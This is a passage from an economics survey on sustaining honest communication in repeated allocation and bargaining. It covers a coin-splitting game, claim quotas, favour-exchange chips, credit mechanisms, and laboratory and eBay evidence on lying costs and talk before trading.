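In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) ran an experiment on repeated communication. Honesty was an equilibrium, but the outcomes looked more like babbling. They attribute this to participants' failure to agree on how to share the gains from honest information. When participants could coordinate on paying the informed side an "information rent", honesty emerged. This is consistent with the minister's need to compensate his official, although people may fail to agree on how much even when both would benefit.

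### Values that last

If each player draws a value once and keeps it permanently, one honest round would reveal both values. A low-value player with a high-value rival would then have to ask for nothing in every later round.

No punishment can enforce this, because a player who always asks for ten gets at least five coins a round whatever the rival does. Each type must therefore average at least five coins in any equilibrium, and exactly five because there are only ten coins to share. The players' joint payoff is again 55, no matter how patient they are or how much they talk.

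When values change from round to round, coins in different rounds work like different goods, so players can give up coins while each is worth 1 in return for more coins when each is worth 10. A player whose value never changes has no such trade to make.

Between these extremes, players must be more patient to stay honest the longer their values last. Honesty is hardest to sustain when a low-value player faces a high-value rival and expects both values to last for a while. Under the threat of permanent greedy play, δ must be at least 0.55 if each player's value has a 50% chance of carrying over to the next round and is otherwise redrawn, and at least 0.88 if that chance is 90%.

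Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, likewise found that a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently only if their values are not too persistent. They also distinguish greater patience from more frequent meetings. Traders who meet daily instead of monthly wait less time for the next round, but their values are also less likely to have changed by then, so meeting more often does not necessarily help.

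Efficiency is sometimes possible even when types are permanent. The supplement to *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) gives conditions under which firms whose costs never change can still leave production to the lowest-cost firm. A high-cost firm may earn almost nothing if its rivals compete on price, so the cartel can threaten it with price competition. A similar threat would be weaker in the coin game, where even the weakest player is sure of five coins.

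### Building and spending credibility

A player's attitude to honesty may stay the same from one split to the next even if the value of the coins changes. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. Promises prove nothing, so people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful service. A person with bad motives also has a reason to do this for a while and then exploit the trust gained. Bénabou and Laroque later extended the model to advisers who may be honestly mistaken. According to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), they found that a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

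Lying is more tempting when the present stakes are large compared with what is still to come, so the parties can protect themselves by starting small. With two rounds of ten coins, selfish players were honest in the first round only if there was at least a 36 percent chance that their rival was principled. If they divide five coins first and fifteen later, a lie gains half as much and the resulting loss of trust forfeits one and a half times as much, so a 12 percent chance is enough. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, reach a similar conclusion about an adviser whose listener may be secretly biased. When the possible bias is large, the stakes start small and grow, and a larger bias makes them start smaller and grow faster. The biased listener sometimes acts against their own interest early on, because the adviser stops providing information once the bias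 is revealed.

Concern for reputation can also make good people lie. In Morris's model, an adviser shares the decision-maker's goals, but he thinks she may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option makes her look biased even if it turns out to be right, because her information is imperfect and a biased adviser would recommend it more often. If she cares enough about being heard in future, she will want to recommend the other option whatever she believes, so he learns nothing from her advice. This would be less of a problem for the coin players, because everyone can check whether a claim of 10 was true once the values come out.

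In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) considered senders who differ in how much they dislike lying. If receivers think the sender might be someone who would never find a lie worthwhile, the best payoff available to every other kind of sender falls.

Reputation can rule out the equilibria in which nobody listens, but not always. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, describe a firm that tells each new customer whether it will provide high or low quality. Customers can see whether the firm has kept its word in the past, and some firms always keep their word. Even so, there is an equilibrium in which every firm announces low quality and nobody buys. Customers take a promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is opportunistic, so honest firms avoid making one.

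That equilibrium disappears if customers think the firm occasionally has no choice about quality, perhaps because a contractor is ill and can't do good work, or an inspection rules out bad work. Honest firms then make each announcement at least sometimes, so a promise of high quality can no longer be so damaging. Whenever a customer doubts the firm and it keeps its word, its reputation improves, so customers can doubt it in only a limited number of rounds. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient firm is then guaranteed nearly the payoff it would get if customers always believed it.

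## Repeated splits in which values never come to light

If the players never learn each other's values, they can't punish lies directly. A low-value player who claims 10 looks exactly like a high-value player who claims 10, because both say the same thing and take the same number of coins. If every claim of 10 led to greedy play, honest high-value players would suffer as often as liars. In the earlier false-alarm formula, q would equal e, which no amount of patience can offset.

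Greedy requests are still visible, so the players can punish anyone who says "1" and then asks for ten coins. Frequent lying also shows up in the record of claims, because an honest player claims 10 in about half of all rounds and would do so 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. The players can't check claims, but they can count them, and they can make each claim of high value use up something the claimant will want later.

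### One high claim in two rounds

Suppose the coin game has two rounds of equal weight, and each player must say "high" in one and "low" in the other. This is the smallest possible claim quota. If only one player says "high", that player gets the coins, and if both say the same thing, each gets five. Neither player knows their second value until the second round begins.

An honest rival says "high" in the first round half the time, so a player can expect these numbers of coins:

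| | Rival says "high" first | Rival waits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player says "high" first | 5, then 5 | 10, then 0 | 7.5, then 2.5 |
| Player waits | 0, then 10 | 5, then 5 | 2.5, then 7.5 |

Saying "high" in the first round brings a player five more coins in that round and five fewer in the second. A second-round coin will be worth 5.5 on average, so a player should say "high" first only if a coin is worth more than that to them now. A player with value 10 says "high" in the first round and a player with value 1 waits, so both are honest in that round even though nobody will ever check.

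A player who starts with value 10 expects 75 in the first round and 13.75 in the second, and one who starts with value 1 expects 2.5 and then 41.25. The average total is 66.25, or 33.125 a round, which achieves half the possible gain over the 27.5 a round from greedy play. All of this gain comes from the first round. In the second, each player has to say the opposite of what they said in the first, whatever their new value is, so the average payoff falls back to 27.5.

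Players need only a little patience to be honest here. If the second round has weight δ, a low-value player still prefers to wait when 5.5δ > 1, that is, when δ is above about 0.18.

The calculation assumes that something enforces the quota. A player who has used up their claim may draw a value of 10 in the second round and have to let the rival take everything, even though asking for ten coins would bring a payoff of 50. An arbitrator who counts claims and sets the shares can enforce the quota without knowing anyone's values. Without an arbitrator, the players could repeat the two-round cycle indefinitely and respond to any breach by playing greedily forever after, but this deters breaches only if δ is at least 0.89. The threshold was 0.31 when values came to light, because the player who gave way then always had a value of 1.

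### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that the losses from private information become negligible when people face many independent copies of the same decision. Each person reports a type for every copy, and the reports must contain each type as often as its known probability implies. If a value of 10 has probability one half, a player facing 100 splits must claim it exactly 50 times. The mechanism then applies the desired rule to each copy as if the reports were true.

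The proof combines two ideas. First, with many copies, the types a person draws will probably occur in nearly the required proportions, so the quota forces few lies. Second, the person has no reason to tell additional lies by swapping reports between copies. A swap that helped the person would hurt no one else, because the others would face the same mix of reports as before. But the theorem applies only to rules that, before types are known, cannot be changed to help one person without hurting another.

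Jackson and Sonnenschein also show that a party who is as truthful as the quota allows gets nearly the target payoff whatever the others do, and that payoffs approach the target in every equilibrium. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected the theorem's limit on the number of lies, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

In the coin game, saying "high" adds exactly five coins to a player's share whatever the rival says, since it raises the share from zero to five or from five to ten. A quota therefore gives each player a fixed number of five-coin bonuses, and a player who weighs all rounds equally will use them in rounds with value 10 for as long as possible. The player has to lie only when the number of high values differs from the quota.

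| Rounds | False statements | Payoff a round | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33.1 | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 34.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 12% | 36.0 | 75% |
| 20 | 9% | 36.8 | 82% |
| 100 | 4% | 37.9 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 38.5 | 97% |

The loss shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, derive a similar bound for any finite number of types. For example, if a doctor must meet a quota when prescribing one of three medications to each of 200 patients, the expected share of patients who get the wrong one is at most 10 percent. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no other scheme without payments can offer a better general guarantee. Losses may shrink faster in some problems. For repeated trade between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a slightly richer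 mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially.

Under a quota, a player who makes a claim gives up a later claim instead of money. Ball and Kattwinkel explain that, with enough decisions, quotas can come close to all the rules under which payments could have kept the players honest in a single decision, and only to those rules.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows how likely each type is, that types are independent across people and decisions, and that values are private. When the decisions come one after another, people must also be patient, because a claim saved for later is worth little to someone who discounts the future heavily. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Robert Townsend with an early version from 1982, in which a person with an uncertain income could claim to be short of money only a limited number of times.

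### Owing a favour

Players without an arbitrator can keep their own account of who owes whom. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, credit Markus Möbius with introducing *chip strategies* in a 2001 model of favour exchange. A player who does a favour receives an imaginary chip, which entitles them to a favour later. A player who runs out of chips gets no more favours until they do one.

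Suppose the coin players share a single chip. The player holding it is the creditor, and the other is the debtor. Both state their values. If the debtor has value 1 and the creditor has value 10, the debtor asks for nothing and receives the chip. In all other cases, both ask for ten coins and the creditor keeps the chip.

The creditor expects 40 in the current round and the debtor 26.25. Since the chip will change hands at some point, the advantage of holding it in the next round is worth

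13.75δ / (1 − δ/2)

today. At δ = 0.9 this is 22.5. A debtor with value 1 is glad to give up five coins worth 5 in total to get the chip, while one with value 10 would not give up 50 for it. The creditor faces the opposite choice and wants to spend the chip only when the extra coins are worth more than 22.5. Both are therefore honest, and they remain so as long as the chip is worth at least 5, which requires δ to be at least 0.31.

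The two players average 33.125 a round, the same as under the two-round quota, but they need much less patience because neither ever gives way when their coins are worth 10. They also don't need a punishment, because a debtor who always pretends to have a high value remains the debtor, and both players then get what greedy play would give them.

More chips allow more favours before one player runs out. Increasing the number in circulation from two to ten raises the players' average from 35.0 to 37.7, but it also raises the minimum δ from 0.68 to 0.98, since a player who already has nine chips may not need a tenth for a long time. Olszewski and Safronov prove that very patient players come close to full efficiency in a broad class of symmetric games of this kind, with two players and two types each.

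Exchanging one chip per favour can fail when there are more types. Suppose a coin could also be worth 4. A player with that value should give way to a rival with value 10, losing 20, so a chip must be worth at least 20. The same player should spend a chip to take the coins from a rival with value 1, gaining 20, so a chip must be worth at most 20. But a chip is worth less to a player who already has many, so its value can't stay at exactly 20. Olszewski and Safronov report that more elaborate chip strategies can solve this problem for most two-player games.

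### Debts that shrink and debts paid in ties

Favours need not be exchanged one for one. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn let the exchange rate depend on how much each side is already owed, and let debts grow or shrink over time. According to Olszewski and Safronov, Hauser and Hopenhayn's numerical results show quite large gains from these changes for some parameter values.

In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) explain why a debt might shrink. In each period of their model, one of two players may privately receive income, which is worth more on average if passed to the other. A creditor who receives income could keep it and pretend that none had arrived. If the debt shrinks whenever nobody passes anything on, a creditor who does this loses part of what they are owed, so they have a reason to share. The best arrangement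 in the model can begin with a "honeymoon", when neither side owes anything and both can be fully generous.

Players can avoid waste altogether by repaying favours when their values are equal. The colluding firms studied by Athey and Bagwell repaid favours in ties even though no firm ever saw another's costs. Suppose that in the coin game the player with the higher value always gets all ten coins, and the player who gets none becomes the creditor. When the values are equal, the creditor gets seven coins and the debtor three, and the debt remains.

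At δ = 0.9, being the creditor rather than the debtor in the next round is worth 18 today. A low-value player who falsely claims a value of 10 gets five more coins on average, worth 5 to that player. But half the time the lie makes the player the debtor instead of the creditor, an average loss of 9, so honesty is better. A high-value player would gain 50 from those coins, so that player claims them. The players average 38.75 a round, the whole possible gain, without ever learning each other's values.

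This version does need a threat of punishment, because in a tie between two high-value players the debtor accepts a payoff of 30 when asking for ten coins would bring 50. Everyone can see that request, so the players can punish it with greedy play, which at δ = 0.9 is more than enough to deter it.

### A buyer who pays for low prices later

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser proved that talk is useless before a single sale at a posted price, but they give an example in which it helps when sales are repeated. The seller's cost is always zero, and the buyer's value in each round is $4 or $9 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9, and neither side may make a loss in any round. Without talk, the seller always charges $9, so she earns an average of $4.50 per round and the buyer gains nothing.

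When the players can talk, they follow a four-round cycle. In the first round, the buyer states his value and the seller charges that amount. She charges the other price for the next three rounds, so a buyer who admits to a value of $9 is then offered a price of $4 for three rounds. If either player departs from the plan, the seller charges $9 in every later round.

A buyer with value $9 could say "$4" and save $5 at once, but would then face three rounds at $9. If he is honest, he can expect to gain $2.50 in each of the three cheap rounds, which is worth

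2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = $6.0975

today. He therefore tells the truth.

The seller is most tempted to cheat in the first cheap round, when she has already collected $9 and owes the buyer three rounds at $4. If she keeps her promise, the next four rounds are worth at least $15.5785 to her, compared with $15.4755 from charging $9 throughout. The true margin is wider, because Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser count only $4 for each of the three rounds after the buyer's report in later cycles. When he reports $4, she charges $9 in those rounds and earns $4.50 on average. As the players become less patient, the buyer's condition fails first, when δ drops below about 0.81.

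Under the arrangement, the seller earns a simple average of $4.81 over the four rounds instead of $4.50, and the buyer gains an average of $0.94 instead of nothing.

The buyer's honesty here depends on the ban on losses. Without it, a buyer with value $4 would gain by claiming $9, because he would lose $5 in the first round but then expect $6.0975 from the cheap rounds. Both types of buyer value money equally and would pay the same $5 for the cheap rounds. In the coin game, by contrast, giving up five coins lowers one type's payoff by 5 and the other's by 50, so a chip can separate the types without such a ban.

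### Credits and promised payoffs

A debt in the coin game changes what a player can expect from later rounds. Economists call that expectation *promised utility*, and a mechanism can adjust it after every report, raising it for players who give up the good and lowering it for those who claim it. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) describes artificial currency as a more practical alternative. Users receive credits that have no value outside the system and bid them for the good in each round, so a high bid leaves fewer credits for later rounds.

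*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for turning a mechanism that uses money into one that uses credits. Each participant starts with a fixed budget. In each round, participants report values, the original mechanism decides who gets the good, and each participant pays in credits what the original mechanism would have charged in cash. Once a participant's budget is too small to cover the largest possible charge, the new mechanism treats all their later reports as zero.

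Such a budget is like a claim quota in that both run down over a fixed number of rounds. *To Spend or to Gain* notes that systems meant to run indefinitely often keep total credit constant instead. Either users pay one another directly, as the coin players do with chips, or the system redistributes what it collects.

The best scheme depends on how values change. Ball and Kattwinkel report that Santiago Balseiro and co-authors designed a mechanism for repeatedly allocating a good without money, and that its losses vanish faster than a quota's as participants become more patient. They also report that Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner found the best mechanism for a person whose value is either high or low and tends to persist. It differs from a quota because a report about today's value also gives information about tomorrow's.

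Recent work aims for guarantees that depend less on such details. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) provides tools to prove how quickly repeated allocation approaches efficiency under general distributions of values. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) studies an auction in which participants bid credits each round and the organizer needs no information about their value distributions. Over many rounds, its price of anarchy is at most 1.283. This ratio compares the best attainable outcomes with those in equilibrium, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the two are equally good.

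### Unusual needs and wrong quotas

A player who draws 10 four times in a row under a quota of two high claims has to say "low" twice. That player still averages five coins a round, as under greedy play, but so does a player who draws 1 four times in a row. A quota shows which rounds a player wants the coins most in, but not whether the player wants them more than usual overall. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) makes the same point about credits, since a budget fixed in advance doesn't grow when a participant's needs turn out unusually high.

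In the coin game, an honest player can expect to do at least as well as under greedy play, whatever values they draw. A trader may not have that assurance. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a seller whose costs happen to be high in all of 500 linked trades. The quota forces her to report low costs in most of them, so she can expect to sell at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each side withdraw after seeing the decisions, but only from all the trades at once.

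The designer can also set a quota wrong from the start. Suppose the designer thinks a value of 10 has a 50 percent probability, but the true figure is 60 percent. Even over a very long series, players must understate their value in about a tenth of all rounds. They average 41 a round, compared with 32 from greedy play and 42.8 from the efficient plan, so they lose a sixth of the possible gain over greedy play.

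With more types, one error can cause several lies. Suppose values can be 1, 4 or 10, and a player must claim each of them once in three rounds but draws 1, 1 and 4. The player could meet this requirement with one lie, by claiming 10 in a round with value 1. But the player gains more by telling two lies, claiming 10 in the round with value 4, where the extra coins are worth more, and 4 in a round with value 1. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies" and show that it multiplies the unavoidable error by at most the number of types minus one. If a quota for one of three medications is one percentage point too low, a doctor with many patients gives the wrong medication to fewer than 2 percent of them. They point out that a posted price would avoid this problem, because people can buy more often than the designer expected.

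### Values that are linked

A short quota is less useful when values persist. Suppose each player's value has some chance of carrying over to the second round and is otherwise redrawn. In the two-round quota, patient players are still honest in the first round. But a player who says "high" first must then say "low", even though their value has probably stayed at 10, so the second round tends to send coins to the player who values them less. The gain over greedy play falls from 5.6 a round to 2.8 if the chance of carrying over is 50 percent, and to about 0.6 if it is 90 percent. If values never change, the gain disappears.

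More patient players can take persistence into account. Ball and Kattwinkel describe a mechanism by Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka that tests whether the whole history of a player's reports is plausible, including how often the player moves from one value to another. As patience grows, payoffs approach the target, but the designer must know exactly how values persist. Olszewski and Safronov also allow for persistent values in their chip strategies, and show that no one needs to run statistical tests if there are only two types.

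Knowing the rival's values can also undermine a quota. In an example adapted from Ball and Kattwinkel, two players divide coins over three rounds and must claim values of 2, 3 and 4 once each. The first player has values of 2, 3 and 4 in that order and is certain that the rival's are 3, 4 and 2. If both are honest, the first player wins only the last round, for a payoff of 40. By copying the rival's claims, the first player ties every round and gets 45. Copying is possible because the first player knows the order of the rival's claims as well as their frequency, which the quota fixes.

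This can't happen with only two possible claims, because claiming "high" then adds five coins whatever the rival claims. Each player wants to use their high claims where their own value is high, even if they know what the rival will do.

### A short series

Short series reduce the gain from a quota even when everyone knows the distribution and draws are independent. Over ten rounds, an enforced quota loses about a quarter of the possible gain because few players draw exactly five high values.

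Without enforcement, a known last round is worse. A chip is worthless after that round, so by backward induction no selfish debtor ever steps aside to earn one. Selfish players who know which round is the last therefore need someone else to keep count of the chips and set the shares.

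## What people say and do in bargaining experiments

So far in this report, players have told the truth only when it benefited them. Many people also dislike lying, and economists represent this dislike as a *lying cost*, an amount that a speaker loses by making a false statement even if nobody finds out. The usual model of cheap talk assumes that the sender has no lying cost and that nobody can punish a lie afterwards, as Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

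### What a dislike of lying can do

A lying cost deters false claims as a fine would, but nobody has to enforce it. If an arbitrator gives the ten coins to whoever declares the higher value, low-value players would gain 5 by lying, so they will be honest as long as their lying cost is more than 5.

Without an arbitrator, the listener must also refrain from asking for too much. A lying cost doesn't stop a low-value player who has honestly said "1" from asking for all ten coins, because a greedy request isn't a lie. The players could solve this by promising beforehand that a low-value player will yield to a high-value one. The plan then works if breaking a promise also costs more than 5.

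Concern for the rival can have the same effect. When a low-value player steps aside for a high-value rival, the player loses 5 and the rival gains 50, so a player who weights the rival's payoff at more than a tenth of their own will step aside willingly. But such a player may still lie by claiming 10, then stepping aside if the rival also claims 10 and taking all ten coins if the rival claims 1. The lie doesn't harm a high-value rival, but it moves 5 from a low-value rival to the liar. For a player who weights the rival's payoff at a fifth of their own, the lie is worth 2 on average, so a lying cost above 2 is enough to keep them honest.

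The listener can also tolerate some liars. If half of all low-value players claim 10, the claim is true two times in three, and the five coins the listener gives up are worth an average of 35 to the claimant instead of 50. The listener will still give up the coins if they give the rival's payoff more than a seventh of the weight of their own.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender who wants the receiver to overestimate the truth, but whose loss from lying grows with the size of the exaggeration. In equilibrium, senders exaggerate and the receiver allows for it. When the truth is low, the receiver can work it out exactly because senders with different true values make different inflated claims. Near the top of the range, too few higher numbers remain for this, so senders all make the highest possible claim and the receiver can't tell them apart.

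There is some evidence that aversion to lying does grow in this way. *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2009) reports a bargaining experiment in which only the seller knew her own skill. Some sellers couldn't communicate, some wrote to the buyer in their own words, and others could send only a ready-made promise, with stronger wording in one treatment than in another. Sellers were more reluctant to lie when the lie was larger or the promise stronger. Messages in the sellers' own words led to the fewest lies and the most efficient outcomes.

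### Offers without words

In a double auction, bids and asks can reveal what a good is worth to each side even if buyer and seller never talk. When values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best equilibrium captures 84 percent of the possible gains, and in it the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus 8.33. In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989), Radner and Schotter reported eight experiments with such auctions. Participants captured a large portion of the gains, and their offers roughly followed straight lines, as in that equilibrium.

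Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that people can behave like this on average without working out the equilibrium. A buyer who expects a random ask between 0 and 100 should bid two thirds of his value. A seller who expects a random bid in the same range should ask for two thirds of her cost plus 33.33. A buyer who expects to meet such a seller should bid two thirds of his value plus 11.11. If a quarter of buyers expect random asks and the rest expect to meet such a seller, their average bid is exactly the equilibrium bid.

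Possajennikov and Saran wanted to know whether honest traders make other people greedier. In their main setting, the seller's cost is 10 or 70 and the buyer's value is 30 or 90, with all combinations equally likely. Every worthwhile trade can take place in equilibrium, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies only when values vary continuously. In this equilibrium, buyers with value 30 and sellers with cost 10 name a price of 30, while buyers with value 90 and sellers with cost 70 name 70.

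The buyer with value 30 gains nothing in this equilibrium, since he always pays 30. If some sellers honestly ask for their cost, he does better by bidding 10, because he loses only trades that would have earned him nothing and pays an honest low-cost seller 10 instead of 20. The efficient equilibrium therefore disappears once there are any honest traders.

The experiment had 272 participants, who each played 40 rounds with changing partners. In half of the treatments, they knew there was a 25 percent chance of facing a computer that always offered exactly its value or cost. Another 32 people played without computers but talked face to face for three minutes before making their offers. The table gives the percentage of pairs who traded. For the treatments with computers, it gives the percentage who would have traded if every participant had faced another person.

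| Buyer's value and seller's cost | Gain from trade | No talk | No talk, possible honest computers | Face-to-face talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 80 | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| 90 and 70 | 20 | 55% | 53% | 79% |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 44% | 44% | 62% |
| 30 and 70 | None | 2% | 2% | 0% |

The honest computers barely changed how people behaved. Without talk, the trading rates in the table imply that people captured about 73 percent of the possible gains, also well short of the efficient equilibrium.

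Participants rarely made honest offers when honesty would have cost them a lot of money. Buyers with value 90 and sellers with cost 10 offered exactly their value or cost only about 7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for buyers with value 30 and 34 percent for sellers with cost 70. In some treatments, the experimenters asked participants to report their value or cost instead of naming a price, although the consequences were the same. This made participants with a value of 30 or a cost of 70 about ten percentage points more likely to be honest, but not the others.

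A lying cost can explain much of this. Suppose low-cost sellers ask for 20 and high-cost sellers ask for 80. A buyer with value 30 gains only 2.5 on average by bidding 20 instead of the true value, while a buyer with value 90 gains 15. If lying costs each of them 5, the first will be honest and the second will lie. But a lying cost doesn't explain why buyers with value 90 were honest more often than sellers with cost 10 (10 percent against 4), since the two roles are symmetric. About a quarter of the participants never made an honest offer and none always did, so people also didn't divide neatly into honest and strategic types.

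### Talking before trading

Valley, Thompson and colleagues found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that conversation can raise efficiency above the 84 percent limit, especially when people talk face to face. Many pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both their valuations, and both people then named it, so they no longer missed worthwhile deals.

McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication. Pairs who could communicate achieved 98 percent of the possible gains. McGinn and colleagues attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals something and the other responds in kind. A selfish buyer who learned that the seller's cost was low would understate his own value instead of revealing it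 truthfully.

In Possajennikov and Saran's experiment, participants exchanged statements about their values and costs in 91 percent of conversations, and both told the truth in 59 percent of those. Of the participants with a value of 30 or a cost of 70, 94 percent were truthful, compared with 56 percent of those with a value of 90 or a cost of 10. Another 36 percent of this second group claimed a value of 30 or a cost of 70.

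When the stated numbers left room for a deal, 89 percent of pairs agreed on one price, nearly always halfway between the two numbers. They kept 86 percent of these agreements. People rarely offered their true value or cost after talking, even if they had just disclosed it, because they offered the agreed price instead.

Efficiency was 88 percent, higher than without talk but lower than McGinn and colleagues found. It was probably lower because participants had only two possible values and couldn't exaggerate just a little. If a buyer with value 90 claims 30 to a seller who admits to a cost of 10, they might settle on 20 instead of 50. But the same claim makes a seller with cost 70 think no deal is possible. Such lies also hurt buyers whose value really is 30, because sellers don't always believe them. In the earlier experiments, values varied continuously, so a buyer could understate his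 value slightly and still leave room for a deal.

Talk doesn't always help. In an experiment by Sopher and Sopher, traders who chatted by computer after learning their values captured 70 percent of the gains, compared with 73 percent without talk. Traders who chatted before learning their values captured 81 percent. This fits the idea that people find it easier to agree on a fair way of trading when they don't yet know their own values. But each treatment had only one session of about 20 people, so a difference of three percentage points means little.

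Sopher and Sopher also offered traders an optional agreement to share the true gain equally, which was possible because the experimenters could reveal both values afterwards. Slightly more than half of the pairs accepted it. With this option and no chat, traders captured 87 percent of the gains when they decided on the agreement before learning their values and 82 percent when they decided after. Chat added two or three percentage points.

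Whether talk helps also depends on what the two people already think of each other. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), anonymous pairs first played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. They then bargained with private values. Communication substantially improved efficiency among people who had cooperated, but had no significant effect on the outcome when one of the two had defected. Cooperators bargained more aggressively and lied more about their values when their partner had defected. A person's reluctance to lie can evidently vary with who is listening, so treating it as fixed is at best an approximation.

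Evidence from real sales is consistent with most of the laboratory results. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let people send messages with their price offers on its desktop version but not in its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14 percent among people who used them because of the change. Buyers and sellers started sending messages at once, but the benefit took time to appear.

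### When only one side knows the size of the pie

In some negotiations, only one side knows how much there is to share. For example, a firm may know its profits when it negotiates wages with a union that doesn't. Economists call the amount to be shared the "pie" and a failure to agree a "strike". The firm will report the size of the pie honestly only if strikes are more common when the pie is small.

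Suppose the pie is $2 or $6 and any deal splits the stated amount equally. If every claim led to a deal, a player with $6 would say "$2", hand over $1 and keep $5 instead of $3. The lie stops being profitable only if a claim of $2 leads to a deal at most 60 percent of the time, because 0.6 × $5 = $3. Players who really have only $2 then lose deals too, even though they told the truth.

Even if the two sides don't split the pie equally, a deal must be at least as likely with the large pie as with the small one. Eager players in the coin example had to expect more coins for the same reason, since a breakdown is a bigger loss when a deal is worth more. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018) prove the result for any number of pie sizes in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*. Their abstract states the prediction backwards, but in both their proof and their data, bargaining fails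 less often as the pie grows.

The two players could always agree if the uninformed player accepted the same payment whatever the size of the pie, but that payment couldn't exceed the smallest possible pie. If pies of $2 and $6 are equally likely, the uninformed player can get at most $2 for certain, while holding out for $6 succeeds half the time and is worth $3 on average. Some failures to agree are then efficient, in the sense that no plan that keeps the informed player honest would be better for the uninformed player and for the informed player at every pie size. If the smaller pie were $4, a certain $4 would be worth more than a 50% chance of $6, and failures to agree would be wasteful.

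Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, compared games of both kinds and let participants exchange messages freely. This condition helped greatly to explain when strikes occurred. Participants differed considerably in their altruism and attitudes to risk, but the main conclusions still held.

Camerer and colleagues used six pie sizes, from $1 to $6, all equally likely. Their 110 participants each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the two players had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's share by moving markers on a screen, and they got nothing if they failed. They couldn't send any other messages.

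Camerer and colleagues worked out two equilibria for comparison. In one, the players split every pie equally, and only a $6 pie is sure to lead to a deal. In the other, they put efficiency first, so deals are certain for pies of $4, $5 and $6, but the uninformed player gets only $2 from each.

| Pie | Deals predicted with equal splits | Deals predicted with efficiency first | Actual deals | Uninformed player's average share in a deal |
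|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, though more slowly than either equilibrium predicts. The players lost an average of $1.13 a round to strikes, out of an average pie of $3.50. They would have lost $0.83 in the equal-split equilibrium and $0.33 in the one that puts efficiency first. Some of the strikes were therefore not needed to keep the informed player honest.

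Fairness clearly influenced the deals. For pies of up to $4, about half the deals were exactly equal splits. For pies of $5 and $6, 31 percent of deals gave the uninformed player $2 and 19 percent gave that player half. Players with a $1 pie typically had to hand over more than half to get a deal, presumably because the other side couldn't tell that they had so little.

More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds of a round. Camerer and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict strikes from the early part of each round. The players' marker movements predicted strikes about as well as the size of the pie did, and using both worked better than using either alone.

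In *Bargaining over a Common Good with Private Information*, Lindahl and Johannesson (2009) studied a game in which two players claim parts of a good one after the other, and only the first knows its size. Private information reduced the first player's claim and profit, although one standard refinement of equilibrium predicts that this player will claim the whole good. Nearly all pairs that coordinated split the good evenly.

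### Several issues at once

When people bargain over several goods, they can reveal information by trading one good against another, even if they never discuss their values. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a theorem by Jackson and co-authors about a buyer and a seller who know the total gain available but not which items it comes from. According to the theorem, every equilibrium is efficient if they can make offers for bundles of items, but no equilibrium is efficient if they can only bargain over one item at a time.

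Suppose the buyer values each of three items, A, B and C, at 50, while they cost the seller 40, 90 and 40. Trading A and C would create a total gain of 20, and B isn't worth trading. The buyer knows that the total is 20 but doesn't know the seller's costs. If only he makes offers, he can offer 30 for any one item, 80 for any two or 130 for all three, each of which would give him the whole 20. The seller would lose money on every bundle except A and C, where 80 exactly covers her costs, so an extra cent makes her accept. Her choice shows the buyer which items are worth trading without her having to say what they cost her.

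If the buyer must make a separate offer for each item, this doesn't work. Offers of 30 each would not cover the seller's costs, and offers of 50 each would leave the buyer with no gain. When both sides can make offers, bundling still leads to an efficient deal, but the two share the gain.

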